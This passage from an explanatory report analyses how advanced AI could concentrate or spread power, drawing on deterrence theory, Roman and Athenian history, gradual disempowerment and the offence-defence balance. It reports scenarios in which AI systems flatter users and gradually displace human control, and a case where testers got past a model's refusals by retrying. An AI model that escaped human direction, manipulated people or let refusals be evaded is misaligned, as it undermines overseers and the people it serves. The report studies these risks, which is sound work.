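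Critics of similar estimates for human extinction go further. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that these numbers do not come from a validated model or method, and that policymakers may mistake them for forecasts that do. *We're all going to die?*, an essay on international relations, contrasts them with lottery odds, which can be calculated from a known distribution. For an unprecedented event, a percentage can express only how confident someone feels. Both objections apply to the 23 percent estimate. The ranking of the routes is more useful because it is based on how well governments can monitor and restrain the companies, which others can test. If a government could no longer understand the systems it is meant to supervise, the share for company leaders should rise.

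### Deterrence by sabotage

Rivalry abroad may lead to a struggle at home, because a government that fears a foreign rival has a reason to centralise AI and rush its deployment. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) propose a way to restrain such rivals, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state about to gain overwhelming superiority in AI would threaten every other state's survival, whether it controlled the technology or lost control of it. Its rivals would therefore sabotage the project, covertly or by cyberattack if possible and by attacking data centres if necessary. Because each state expects this, none tries to gain such superiority. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the leading AI powers are already in this position.

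Whether the threat deters depends on how reliable sabotage is and how much each side has to gain. Let s be the chance that sabotage stops a bid for dominance, G what the state gains if it succeeds and L what it loses if rivals stop it. Deterrence works if

sL > (1 − s)G, which is the same as s > G/(G + L).

If G is 100 and L is 20, sabotage has to work more than 83 percent of the time to deter. If failure also led to a war with a loss of 300, a 25 percent chance of success would be enough. Deterrence is weakest when the potential gain is very large and the only punishment is a damaged data centre. A harsher punishment strengthens deterrence but makes every mistake more dangerous.

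The main objection is that rivals would have to act before they could be sure of the threat. A nuclear attack is visible, and the victim can retaliate afterwards. Sabotage has to come before the leader's AI is strong enough to prevent it, yet a data centre training a decisive system may look much like one serving customers. The decisive advance might also be a new method that needs no unusual building. A state that waits for certainty may lose its only chance to act, but striking too early may start a war over a threat that did not exist. The leader also has reason to hide its progress and to hurry. The arrangement could therefore encourage a first strike, even though it is meant to keep the peace.

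States could reduce this danger by being more open with one another about their AI work. Under the 2026 proposal *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China would agree by 2029 to full transparency about their most advanced AI work, and each would be able to destroy the other's computing capacity if the other cheated. According to gcoleman86, in *The OpenAI Whistleblower Who Puts The Odds Of Human Extinction At Seventy Percent*, the plan would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 and is meant as a recommendation rather than a forecast. Transparency would help each side detect cheating, but it would also show each side where to strike, so the two governments would need considerable trust to begin.

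*We're all going to die?* draws on the work of the political scientist Nathan Sears, who called the modern condition "survival interdependence" because each state's survival increasingly depends on what other states do. Sears argued that treating threats to survival as ordinary matters of national security can make them worse. A secret AI programme that one government considers defensive could look to its rival like a bid for dominance.

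### The late Roman Republic

Rome is a well-documented case of sudden wealth and private force breaking a shared political order. In the second century BC, its armies conquered much of the Mediterranean. The plunder from Macedonia was so large that in 167 BC the Senate stopped collecting the direct tax on Roman citizens, and the tax did not return for more than 120 years. The armies also enslaved enormous numbers of people, including, by ancient accounts, 150,000 in the Greek region of Epirus that year. Rich Romans used slaves to work their estates and needed fewer free labourers, though historians dispute how many small farmers lost their land as a result.

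The Republic's institutions struggled to settle who should benefit. When the tribune Tiberius Gracchus tried to redistribute public land in 133 BC, a group of senators and their followers beat him to death. His brother Gaius died in similar violence twelve years later.

Armies then became loyal to the men who could reward them. In 107 BC, the general Marius recruited volunteers without property, who had no farm to return to. Soldiers increasingly depended on their commanders for land and money, though historians now doubt that Marius changed recruitment as suddenly as older accounts claimed. When political opponents took a valuable eastern command from the consul Sulla in 88 BC, he marched on Rome. All but one of his senior officers deserted him, but his soldiers followed. After winning another civil war in 82 BC, he published lists of enemies whom anyone could kill and whose property the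 state would seize.

Wealth now helped men raise armies, which they could use to gain more wealth. Crassus, who had bought up much of the confiscated property, reportedly said that nobody was rich unless he could pay for an army. Conquering Gaul gave Julius Caesar both money and experienced troops, and in 49 BC he invaded Italy instead of giving up his command. Senators murdered him in 44 BC, a few weeks after he became dictator for life, but did not restore the old order. Three of his supporters, Octavian, Mark Antony and Lepidus, divided power and killed and dispossessed hundreds of rich Romans, partly to pay their soldiers. They then turned on one another, and Octavian defeated Antony in 31 BC. He took Egypt and its treasure the next year, received the name Augustus in 27 BC, and ruled until he died in AD 14.

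Augustus stayed in power by making it harder for others to repeat what he had done. He reduced about 60 legions to 28 and kept most of them in provinces whose commanders he appointed. In AD 6 he set up a treasury, with its own taxes, to pay soldiers when they retired, so they no longer depended on a general to get them land. Rule by one man lasted for centuries, but individual emperors were often in danger. Four men held the throne in AD 69, and more than twenty claimed it between 235 and 284, most of whom died violently.

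In Rome, as in an automated society, the state could do without its citizens' taxes, and rich owners could do without much of their labour. But change came more slowly in Rome, where a century passed between the death of Tiberius Gracchus and Octavian's victory. Roman generals also depended on human soldiers, who, unlike loyal machines, could refuse to fight and sometimes forced them to make peace. In 40 BC, Octavian and Antony were ready to fight each other, but their troops were unwilling, so the two had to come to terms.

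### How the contest could end

A contest of this kind tends to end in secure rule by a few because each victory makes the next one easier. Octavian gained his rivals' legions and treasuries, and the winner of an AI contest could take over the losers' data centres and run more copies of its own systems on them. Winners also have good reason to stop others from taking power the way they did, and AI might let them do so more thoroughly than Octavian could.

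Even if a decisive victory is unlikely in any given year, it becomes likely over time. Suppose that one contender has a 5 percent chance each year of winning secure control. The chance that this happens within 50 years is 92 percent. If a secure ruler then has only a 0.1 percent chance each year of falling back into a contest, the society will spend

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.001) = 98 percent

of its time under secure rule in the long run. If the winner is no safer than earlier contenders and faces a yearly risk of 5 percent, the figure is only half. The outcome therefore depends less on how often somebody wins than on whether winning brings security, for which loyal machines and the absence of strong foreign rivals would matter most.

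Rome is also only one case, and struggles for power do not always end with a single winner. European states fought one another for centuries after the western empire fell, and none conquered all the rest. When Louis XIV or Napoleon came close to dominating the continent, other states joined forces against him. Weaker holders of AI could do the same, as long as they could see who was ahead and react before the leader gained a decisive advantage. Conflict might also continue because new contenders kept emerging with stolen models, or because AI made attack so much easier than defence that no winner could feel safe.

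Rivals who conclude that none of them can win might share power under agreed rules, as Venice's leading merchants did in the Great Council. They could include the wider population in the agreement if they need its support, or they could leave everyone else out. Either way, they would need to keep enough independent power to enforce the agreement, and one of them might later use that power to break it.

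## Diffuse access in a stable society

Rivals who agree to share power might extend the agreement to everyone else, so that most people have capable AI and the rules apply to the strong as well as the weak. In such a society, the baker can choose among several suppliers and run a model on her own machine if they all fail her. She owns part of the AI economy, courts protect what she owns, and she can help vote out the people who run the government's AI systems. Some of her neighbours might be far richer, but none of them could cut off her income or her access to AI acting alone.

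### Income and political power without work

People who no longer earn wages are safer if their income comes from several independent sources. Suppose a household lives on one public payment, and there is a 2 percent chance each year that the government stops it. Over 30 years, the chance of losing the payment is 45 percent. If the household instead receives a fifth of its income from each of five independent sources with the same risk, it has about a one in ten chance each year of losing at least one, but the chance of losing all five in the same year is about three in a billion. The sources might include a pension fund, shares in rival AI companies, a local trust and machines that the household owns. If one ministry could freeze all of them, they would count as a single source.

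Competition among AI suppliers would keep prices close to costs and let customers leave a supplier that censored or spied on them. Drago and Laine also hope that locally adapted models would keep small businesses useful for longer, since a baker, for example, knows things about her customers that a distant company does not. They expect this advantage to shrink as AI improves, until people's main role is to own AI systems and decide what the systems should aim for.

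In politics, people would need ways to inform themselves, organise, and refuse or leave. Instead of going on strike, they might refuse by moving savings out of a company or declining to run software the government wanted on every household's machine. To leave, they would need property they could take with them and somewhere that would admit them. Widely owned machines could also make the government depend on a large number of taxpayers again, but only if the owners controlled the machines. If ten million people owned shares in one data centre, the government could collect the tax from its manager and ignore the shareholders.

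A stable society with diffuse access to AI has four main requirements. Control of AI has to be as widely spread as its use, or the suppliers could change the terms on which everyone else uses it. Protection has to take fewer resources than attack, so that one malicious group cannot ruin thousands of peaceful ones. Courts have to enforce property rights against powerful people, because most people would live on what they owned. And the state has to be strong enough to keep order but still answerable to the people it protects.

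### The narrow corridor

The last requirement is difficult because a state that can protect the baker from thieves can also rob her. Acemoglu and Robinson examine this problem in *The Narrow Corridor* (2019). Without a state, people can avoid constant violence only through restrictive customs, which the book calls a "cage of norms", according to MIT News. A state can free people from these customs, but if it becomes much stronger than society, the state itself takes away their freedom. Liberty lasts only in a corridor between these dangers, where the state's capacity and people's ability to organise grow together. The book calls this race between state and society the Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

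Acemoglu and Robinson (2023), in *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?*, present a formal model in which elites build up state capacity, making the economy more productive but also helping them control society. Society responds by building up its own capacity for collective action. The state stays weak if society starts out much stronger than the elite, and becomes despotic if the elite starts out much stronger. A more even starting balance can lead to an inclusive state, with both sides strong.

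A simplified example shows why the initial balance of power between state and society matters. Suppose the stronger side wins a political dispute unless luck reverses the result, and luck can shift the gap between them by up to 10 points in either direction, with every value equally likely. If the state leads by 4 points, society wins 30 percent of the time, and each point of strength it gains raises its chance by 5 percentage points. If the state leads by 15, society never wins, and gaining one point doesn't improve its chance. People then have little reason to keep paying for unions, newspapers and lawsuits, so the gap persists or widens.

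AI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. Automated police might give the state a 15-point lead before people had time to organise, while powerful models in private hands might let some groups ignore the state altogether. A country would be more likely to stay in the corridor if courts, journalists and opposition parties gained equally capable AI at about the same time as the government.

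*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) uses language models' ratings of state and society to place countries relative to the corridor. Britain stays inside it throughout, while China leaves after 1949 and Iran after 1979, as the state becomes dominant in each. Colombia scores about 6.4 for society and 5.7 for the state in 2019, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo ends at about 3.2 for each. These results largely match the book's classification, but the models may have learned it from the book or its reviews, so the match is weak evidence for the theory. The paper also dates a rise in state power under Mobutu to before Congo's independence in 1960, although he seized power in 1965.

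### Classical Athens

Athens is one of the ancient cases that Acemoglu and Robinson use. It is the best-documented early example of a society in which many people shared both military force and political power. Its democracy dates from reforms in 508 BC. In 483 BC, the city received a windfall from its silver mines and considered paying ten drachmas to every citizen. The politician Themistocles persuaded the citizens to build warships instead, and three years later the fleet helped defeat a Persian invasion at Salamis.

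Each Athenian warship needed about 170 rowers, so a fleet of 200 needed about 34,000. Infantrymen bought their own armour and mostly came from families with some property, but a poor man could row. An anonymous critic of the democracy conceded in the fifth century BC that the poor deserved their large share of power because they rowed the ships that made Athens strong. Rowing probably helped poor citizens gain a full part in the democracy, but it did not create it, since the reforms of 508 BC came a generation before the great fleet.

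In classical Athens, every adult male citizen could speak and vote in the assembly. The city chose most officials by lot and drew its juries from a panel of 6,000 citizens. From around the 450s BC it paid jurors, and after about 400 BC it also paid citizens to attend the assembly, so poor men could afford to take part. Rich men had to pay for warships and festivals.

These citizens were perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the population. Women, slaves and resident foreigners had no vote, although the foreigners paid a special tax and served in the armed forces. Slaves mined the silver that paid for the fleet, and some also rowed in it. The only large-scale reward on record came in 406 BC, when Athens freed slaves who rowed at the battle of Arginusae and apparently made them citizens. Military service therefore strengthened the position of existing citizens much more reliably than it helped anyone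 else.

After full automation, machines could do the work that slaves did in Athens, so citizens could have free time without enslaving anyone. But they might still want to stop others from becoming citizens. In 451 BC, Athens restricted citizenship to people with two Athenian parents. If a society paid every member a share of its AI income, its members would have a similar motive to exclude others, because each new member would reduce everyone else's share.

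Poor citizens' military power also helped protect the democracy. In 411 BC, oligarchs took over the city while much of the fleet was at Samos. The crews refused to accept the new regime, and it fell within about four months. After defeating Athens in 404 BC, Sparta backed a government of thirty men who killed about 1,500 people. Democrats fought their way back the next year, and both sides swore to an amnesty that largely held. The law also helped protect the democracy, since any citizen could prosecute a man for proposing an illegal decree. Tribute from subject cities had paid for much of the fleet, but the democracy outlasted the empire by more than 80 years.

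Macedon, a stronger foreign power, finally ended Athenian democracy. Philip II defeated Athens and its allies in 338 BC but left the democracy in place. Athens revolted after the death of his son Alexander, and in 322 BC the Macedonians defeated its fleet, garrisoned its harbour and limited political rights to men who owned property worth at least 2,000 drachmas. At least 12,000 men lost their rights. Athenians later restored the democracy several times, though its survival usually depended on foreign kings.

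Athenian democracy broke down three times in 186 years, counting the two oligarchies and the final defeat. That is a rate of about 1.6 percent a year, which gives a political order an even chance of surviving 43 years. Athens was therefore only moderately stable, but it recovered quickly from both oligarchies because ordinary citizens still had weapons, ships and leaders. People who lost control of automated weapons might have no comparable means of regaining it.

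### Whether small advantages would compound

Widely spread access can become concentrated without a coup. Suppose a thousand groups own equal shares of all AI assets, and one group's assets grow 5 percent a year faster than everyone else's. That group would own half the total after about 142 years. A 20 percent advantage, which might come from better research or cheaper electricity, would shorten this to about 38 years.

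Assets have to return to wider ownership faster than the leader pulls ahead, which could happen through imitation by competitors, the division of fortunes among heirs, or taxes. Suppose a fixed fraction of everyone's assets is redistributed equally each year. The table shows where the leader's share settles if its advantage is 5 percent.

| Fraction returned to equal ownership each year | Leader's eventual share |
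|---|---|
| 0% | Nearly everything |
| 2% | 58% |
| 5% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 0.18% |

The result changes sharply once the fraction exceeds

1 − 1/1.05 = 4.8 percent,

because it then cancels the leader's advantage. For an advantage of 20 percent, the threshold is about 17 percent. A government that set the fraction at 2 percent and planned to raise it if necessary might wait too long, because a group that owned half the economy could use its wealth to block the change. Venice's leading families similarly used political power to close the trade that had made many of them rich.

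### Gradual disempowerment

Even if ownership stayed equal, competition could make everyone less powerful. Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could end institutions' need for human labour and also weaken people's influence as voters and customers, even if nobody tried to seize power:

1. Firms that hand their work to AI undercut those that employ people. They later hand over decisions too, because human managers are slow and expensive.
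2. AI systems produce most culture and much of people's companionship. In the past, an idea that made its followers unproductive tended to die out with them. Once machines do the work and spread the ideas, harmful ideas can last much longer.
3. In government, AI systems draft and apply the laws, and human involvement comes to look like a delay or a security risk.
4. Losses in one area cause losses in the others. For example, wealthy automated firms lobby for looser rules, while a culture that admires AI makes voters more willing to accept them.

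A baker might prefer to run her shop herself, but if an automated bakery next door sells bread at half the price, she has to automate or close. A society with many independent owners of AI could be especially exposed to this pressure, because no single owner could stop the others from automating.

The process could begin before AI replaces people. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in real chatbot use, predicts that people working without AI will first compete with people who use it. If AI pulls its users' work away from human values, but they still outperform everyone else, much of the economy's output could drift from those values too.

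### Whether owners would keep control

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes, argues that people would lose their wages but not necessarily their wealth, because they would still own capital and their AI systems could invest it as well as any competitor could. Even if AI systems earned wages, abundant copies would push those wages down, and governments could tax them heavily. The economic argument therefore points to inequality, since many people own no capital, but not to the disempowerment of everyone.

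The critic also doubts that the people in charge would allow themselves to lose control. The leaders of a few dominant states and companies could ask truthful AI systems where events were heading and agree to slow down. An informal guess in the notes is that, if developers solve alignment, the disempowerment of all humans is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The main disagreement is whether owners and leaders would still direct the systems that act in their name.

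Kulveit replied in the comments under *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that someone can keep formal power after losing real power. Britain's tax authority collects money in the name of a king who no longer decides how to spend it. A government's AI systems might similarly serve the institution rather than its leaders, who would end up approving whatever the systems proposed. If the systems instead obeyed the president personally, the country would be moving towards dictatorship.

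Another commenter objected that British kings did not lose power peacefully. Charles I lost a civil war and was executed, and later monarchs gave way partly because they feared the same fate. If people would fight to keep control of AI, the change might look more like a violent takeover than a gradual loss. The choice Kulveit presents between a self-governing bureaucracy and a dictatorship is also too narrow. Human civil servants already follow ministers' orders within legal limits, and AI systems could do the same if courts and legislators remained able to check them.

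The replies are stronger on property, because wages limit the damage from a single theft. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, while a pensioner who loses her pension may have nothing. In the same discussion, one of Kulveit's co-authors pointed out that some owners might knowingly give up control, for example by accepting a century of wealth and power and then letting their AI do as it pleased. Others would then have to make similar deals to keep up. Even people who wanted to stop might fail to agree on how to divide the gains from cooperation.

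The critic also constructed the most convincing version of the threat, with about twenty leading developers, several rival blocs and hundreds of companies adapting their models. In this scenario, customers prefer AI that flatters them, truthful systems lose market share, and rival states cannot verify one another's promises. According to the notes, this is more convincing than expected but still unlikely, partly because power would probably be concentrated enough for the main actors to coordinate. A society with diffuse access could not rely on such coordination and would need enforceable common rules, because so many people could break an informal agreement.

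### Whether voters could stop it

Voters could make such rules. A majority might tax automated firms, require human approval for important government decisions, or forbid companies without human owners. Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for including feedback that makes the danger worse but leaving out feedback that would slow it. He argues that people would interpret what was happening, organise and resist, so a decline without serious opposition is unlikely. He thinks conflict over the anticipated arrival of advanced AI could transform society before the technology does. His argument weakens the prediction of a quiet decline but not the case for expecting instability, since resistance could turn violent or bring a dictator to power.

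People might not resist a change they had come to like. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that a loss of influence over culture is hard for people to notice, because culture shapes the preferences by which they judge it. Elections and boycotts correct only what people object to. This is a real weakness of voting, but the argument is difficult to test, because people whom AI had manipulated and people who had changed their minds for good reasons would both say they were content.

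*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how voters could keep their rights but lose their influence. In this scenario, AI-run information systems direct attention to dramatic crises, governments move experts and money away from slower problems, and officials lose the skills to question what AI recommends. In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity declines beyond recovery in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 years with standard safeguards. The simulation isn't based on a comparable record of real institutions, so these dates are not useful forecasts. The mechanism is plausible, though, and researchers could test for it by checking whether officials can still find serious errors in AI advice.

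People might also use their votes to fight over income. David Duvenaud, another co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, told 80,000 Hours that people who lived on state payments might become something like full-time activists, because their main way to get richer would be to persuade the government to pay their group more. Their rivals could eventually include digital beings that seemed more deserving and cost less to support. These struggles would matter less if people had income from assets that no government could easily reassign.

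*Position* (2026) proposes taxes on AI use and argues for passing them before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens, much as Leicht argues for early deals with workers. It supports this with the false claim that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, but the argument about timing does not depend on that claim.

### Many communities under shared rules

Some people would want to automate nearly everything, while others would want to keep human teachers, priests or bakers. One proposal is to let them live in separate communities under a few common rules, a framework the philosopher Robert Nozick described in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Each community could set its own way of life, as long as its members were free to leave.

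In *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?*, Ramsahoye (2026) applies this idea to a world with AGI. He asks how well communities preserve their own cultures and how easily people and ideas can move between them. The answers to these two questions combine to give four main outcomes.

| | Closed boundaries | Open boundaries |
|---|---|---|
| **Communities preserve their cultures** | Separate societies that people cannot leave | Distinct societies with free movement between them |
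| **Communities lose their cultures** | Lasting stagnation | One culture absorbs the rest |

Ramsahoye favours distinct societies with free movement, but the measures that protect a community's culture can also trap its members. A community exposed to AI-made propaganda might block outside messages, then restrict travel, and eventually stop its members from leaving. It could also use AI to shape people so that they never want to leave, and a legal right to leave would then give them little protection. A similar problem arises for children even without AI, because they cannot choose another way of life if their community never tells them about it.

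Someone would have to stop communities from attacking one another and enforce their members' right to leave. Suppose there are 100 communities, and one of them imprisons its members. Stopping it would take 30 units of effort and would be worth 1 unit to each of the other 99. Together they would gain 69, but any community that acted alone would lose 29, so each has reason to wait for the others. A common enforcer could solve this problem, but if it were stronger than any single community, it could also conquer them one at a time.

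Nozick would limit the enforcer to a minimal state that protects people against force, theft and fraud. Ramsahoye proposes a virtual parliament in which AI systems represent different cultures. Such a parliament could decide who had broken the rules, but it would need force to act against a community that ignored its decisions, and a reliable way to prevent any other use of that force.

Athens showed how an enforcer can become a ruler. In 478 BC, Greek cities formed an alliance against Persia under Athenian leadership. Many preferred to contribute money instead of ships, which built up the Athenian fleet while their own navies disappeared. When Naxos tried to leave around 470 BC, Athens besieged it and forced it back into the alliance. By 431 BC, only Chios and Lesbos still supplied their own ships, and Athens ruled the alliance as an empire while remaining a democracy for its own citizens.

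The alliance might have stayed voluntary for longer if more cities had kept their fleets. Communities with AGI could similarly keep their own forces and lend them to a common enforcer for particular operations, so that the enforcer could act only with broad support. But communities could also use these forces to attack one another, so the arrangement would last only if defending a community took fewer resources than destroying it.

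## Diffuse access in an unstable society

If destroying a community takes fewer resources than defending it, wide access to AI equips attackers faster than anyone can stop them. The baker still has a capable model and a share in the AI economy. But a gang on another continent, beyond the reach of her police, has the same model, and her government cannot promise that her savings or her city will be safe next year.

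### Private protection

Such an economy could still grow quickly, because machines can build more machines inside a guarded compound. Insecurity does more damage to trade. If a product passes through 12 independent owners, and thieves or extortionists take 3 percent at each step, 69 percent (0.97¹²) reaches the customer. An owner who makes everything in one compound loses only 3 percent, so he will choose this even if it raises his production costs by up to 40 percent.

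Advanced chips are very hard to make without long supply chains, because some inputs come from a single company or country. A society that could not protect those supply chains might have to rely on its existing chips until AI found a simpler way to make new ones.

Protection also costs less per household when more households share it. If a system that stops drones over a neighbourhood costs a million dollars a year, ten households pay 100,000 dollars each and a thousand pay 1,000. People therefore choose large protectors, and small ones lose their customers. Robert Nozick expected competing protection agencies in one territory to give way to a dominant one, and thought that a minimal state could arise this way without violating anyone's rights. The outcome could also be worse, because a protector strong enough to keep raiders out can also raise its price and stop its clients from leaving.

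The official state might survive, but its courts would issue judgments that the winners had to enforce themselves. Alliances would be hard to keep. Suppose three equally strong groups dispute 90 million dollars, and any two can overpower the third. If A and B agree to take 45 million each, C can offer A 60 million and keep 30 million. B would then get nothing, so it can offer C 45 million. Whatever the division, one group can offer another a better deal, so the groups have to stay armed even when nobody wants a war.

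### The offence-defence balance

The offence-defence balance is the cost of an attack compared with the cost of preventing it. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance, pt 1*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, expresses it as a ratio. If an invader has to spend three times as much as the defender, the balance is 3:1 and favours defence. If the invader has to spend half as much, the balance is 1:2 and favours offence.

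The essay's main point is that there are many such balances, which depend on who attacks whom and for what. In its example, one country would have to spend three times as much to seize half of its neighbour's land as the neighbour would spend to stop it. The neighbour could seize half of the first country's land for a sixth of what defence would cost. Multiplying the two ratios gives

3 × 1/6 = 1/2.

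The result is below 1, so attack is comparatively the better use of money for both countries. If the first country fortifies its border until attack and defence there cost the same, the product rises to 3, and both do better by defending. But the new walls might also keep out a disease, which could tempt a third country to release a biological weapon that it had feared would spread back to its own people. Similarly, a society could protect itself well against ransomware and burglary but remain vulnerable to an engineered pandemic.

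The balance also changes with how much each side invests. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, modelled ground invasions and cyberattacks that use undiscovered software flaws. In both models, growing investment favours offence at first and defence later. A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose a program has 20 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find any given flaw with the same probability p. The attacker can use the flaws that only he has found, which on average number

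20 × p(1 − p).

This is about 1 when p is 5 percent, 5 when p is 50 percent and 0.2 when p is 99 percent. If AI steadily improves both sides' searches, the danger peaks midway, when attackers find many flaws and defenders still miss half of them.

An intermediate advantage can be the worst in war, too. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a strong advantage, because a few weapons are enough to deter an attack. When offence has a strong advantage, wars are likely but tend to be short and small. In between, states need large arsenals to keep the peace, and any wars they fight are large. The model has only two states, so it offers little reassurance about a world in which thousands of groups could each kill millions.

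Offensive advantage may also reduce the number of independent powers. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* notes that some theorists expect a region to have fewer states when offense has the advantage, because strong states absorb weak ones. If they are right, an unstable society with diffuse access would tend to become one with concentrated access.

### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

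In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. Governments could have banned physics research, but the secret would have leaked or someone would have rediscovered it. They could hardly have removed all the glass and metal. Bostrom considers it a matter of luck that real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to produce.

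He hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing even crimes that almost everyone opposes, the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

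Bostrom describes four kinds of vulnerability. The last column of the table applies them to access.

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | Effect of adding holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Bombs made from glass, metal and a battery | Raises the risk directly |
| 2a | Powerful actors gain by using destructive force | A nuclear first strike that prevents retaliation | Raises the risk if the new holders are strong enough to strike |
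| 2b | Many people each do a little damage that adds up | Far more severe global warming | Raises the risk, and makes agreement harder |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Gives more people the chance to stumble on it |

He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Restricting particular technologies might buy time, but the only general protection he finds is much stronger policing and global governance. In his "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, which AI monitors for signs of an attack. Monitoring the whole world would cost about 140 dollars per person a year, less than 1 percent of world output.

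Bostrom acknowledges that such a system could protect despots from rebellion, and that if a pernicious ideology captured a world government, political progress might end permanently. He does not say whether, overall, the protection would be worth the danger. A society that adopted such a system would move out of the grid's unstable, diffuse cell by concentrating control over force and information, even if everyone kept a capable model for ordinary work.

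### How the risk grows with the number of holders

Suppose that N people or groups hold AI capable of causing a catastrophe, and that each has an independent yearly chance p of causing one. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If a million holders each have an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is 63 percent. With a thousand holders, it is 0.1 percent. Over ten years, a catastrophe is almost certain with a million holders and has a 1 percent chance with a thousand.

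Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would be impossible to deter from mass destruction. That figure is a share of people, many of whom might never make an attempt, so it is not an estimate of p. But it suggests that one in a million is not absurdly pessimistic.

The table shows how other assumptions change the yearly risk.

| Assumption | A million holders | A thousand holders |
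|---|---|---|
| Independent holders, no defence | 63% | 0.1% |
| Defence stops 90% of attempts | 9.5% | 0.01% |
| Defence stops 99.9% of attempts | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| Holders act together in blocs of 1,000, no defence | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| No defence, plus a 1% chance that a flaw shared by all the systems causes a catastrophe | 64% | 1.1% |

If a defence stopped 99.9 percent of attempts, a million holders would pose the same risk as a thousand with no defence against them. That is a demanding standard when one successful attack could kill millions, though it might be realistic against some kinds of attack.

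Correlated behaviour can lower or raise the risk. If holders act in blocs, perhaps because they share an ideology, attempts occur in fewer years, but many occur at once. A defence that stopped 99 percent of single attacks would almost certainly fail against a thousand simultaneous ones. If every holder runs a copy of the same model, a single flaw or hacker could make all the copies dangerous at the same time. Reducing the number of holders gives little protection against this, so a few holders with identical systems could be less safe than their number suggests.

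Bostrom estimates that even halving the number of malicious people would cut the risk from individuals and small groups by only 5 or 10 percent. Nobody knows whether devastating civilisation with a new technology would take one willing person or a million. If the number required is equally likely to fall within any of the six powers of ten in that range, halving the number of willing people makes a difference only when the number required lies between the old total and the new one. That band covers 0.3 powers of ten, or 5 percent of the range.

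The calculation leaves out what the holders might do to everyone else without causing a catastrophe. Each of a thousand vetted holders might be less likely than a random citizen to start a pandemic but much more likely to set up a dictatorship.

### What cyberattacks reveal about the balance

Cybersecurity offers the best current evidence, because both attackers and defenders already use AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that AI has so far mostly sped up or scaled up existing methods of attack, and that it is uncertain whether attackers or defenders will benefit more. Recorded attacks have increased, but this could partly reflect better detection.

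Attackers and defenders each have structural advantages. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), attackers need only one critical flaw, while defenders have to find and fix them all. But an attack usually takes several steps, and defenders may notice any of them. If they have a 5 percent chance of noticing each step, an attacker completes a 32-step attack unnoticed only 19 percent of the time. The report also describes a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which one AI system found 77 percent of the flaws the organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code, and patched 61 percent.

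*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) tested AI attackers against AI defenders in live hacking contests. When the defenders also had to keep their services running, the study found no statistically significant difference between the two sides' success rates. This is some evidence that attackers do not inevitably have the advantage, but hospitals and town halls fix their systems more slowly than contestants do. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that better defensive tools help only organisations that invest in them. In a society with diffuse access to advanced AI, banks could therefore be well defended while small businesses such as bakeries remain vulnerable.

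The UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that two leading Chinese open-weight models performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

The first of these models, GLM-5.2, matched the closed models of four months earlier on 70 short tasks. It lagged by almost seven months on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The other, DeepSeek V4-Pro, trailed by five months on the short tasks. On the network attack, it did worse than even Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the leading models, so "four to seven months" understates its lag on that test.

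At advertised prices, a long attempt at the network attack cost about 85 dollars with the comparable closed models and 1.19 dollars with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a short task, but the testers got past this by retrying a few times. A developer can ban a customer who misuses a closed model, but not someone who runs a downloaded copy.

AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from these results. The results do not show how soon an open-weight model might help to make a biological weapon, where a single success could do the most harm. The simulated network also had no active defenders, and the results are not evidence of whether open models will soon match the large jumps that some closed models made in April 2026. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that in a later test by AISI and its American counterpart,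 the open-weight model Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but fell far behind the leading American models. Defenders thus have some time to prepare before such abilities spread, but how much is uncertain.

### The case for restricting access

*Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, a forum post, argues that only a central authority can keep the most dangerous capabilities from spreading. It predicts that training costs will fall, so each year of delay would leave more people to monitor and require more intrusive enforcement. The post describes a scenario in which the United States and China jointly control the supply of AI and release versions that, for example, discover medicines but refuse to design pathogens.

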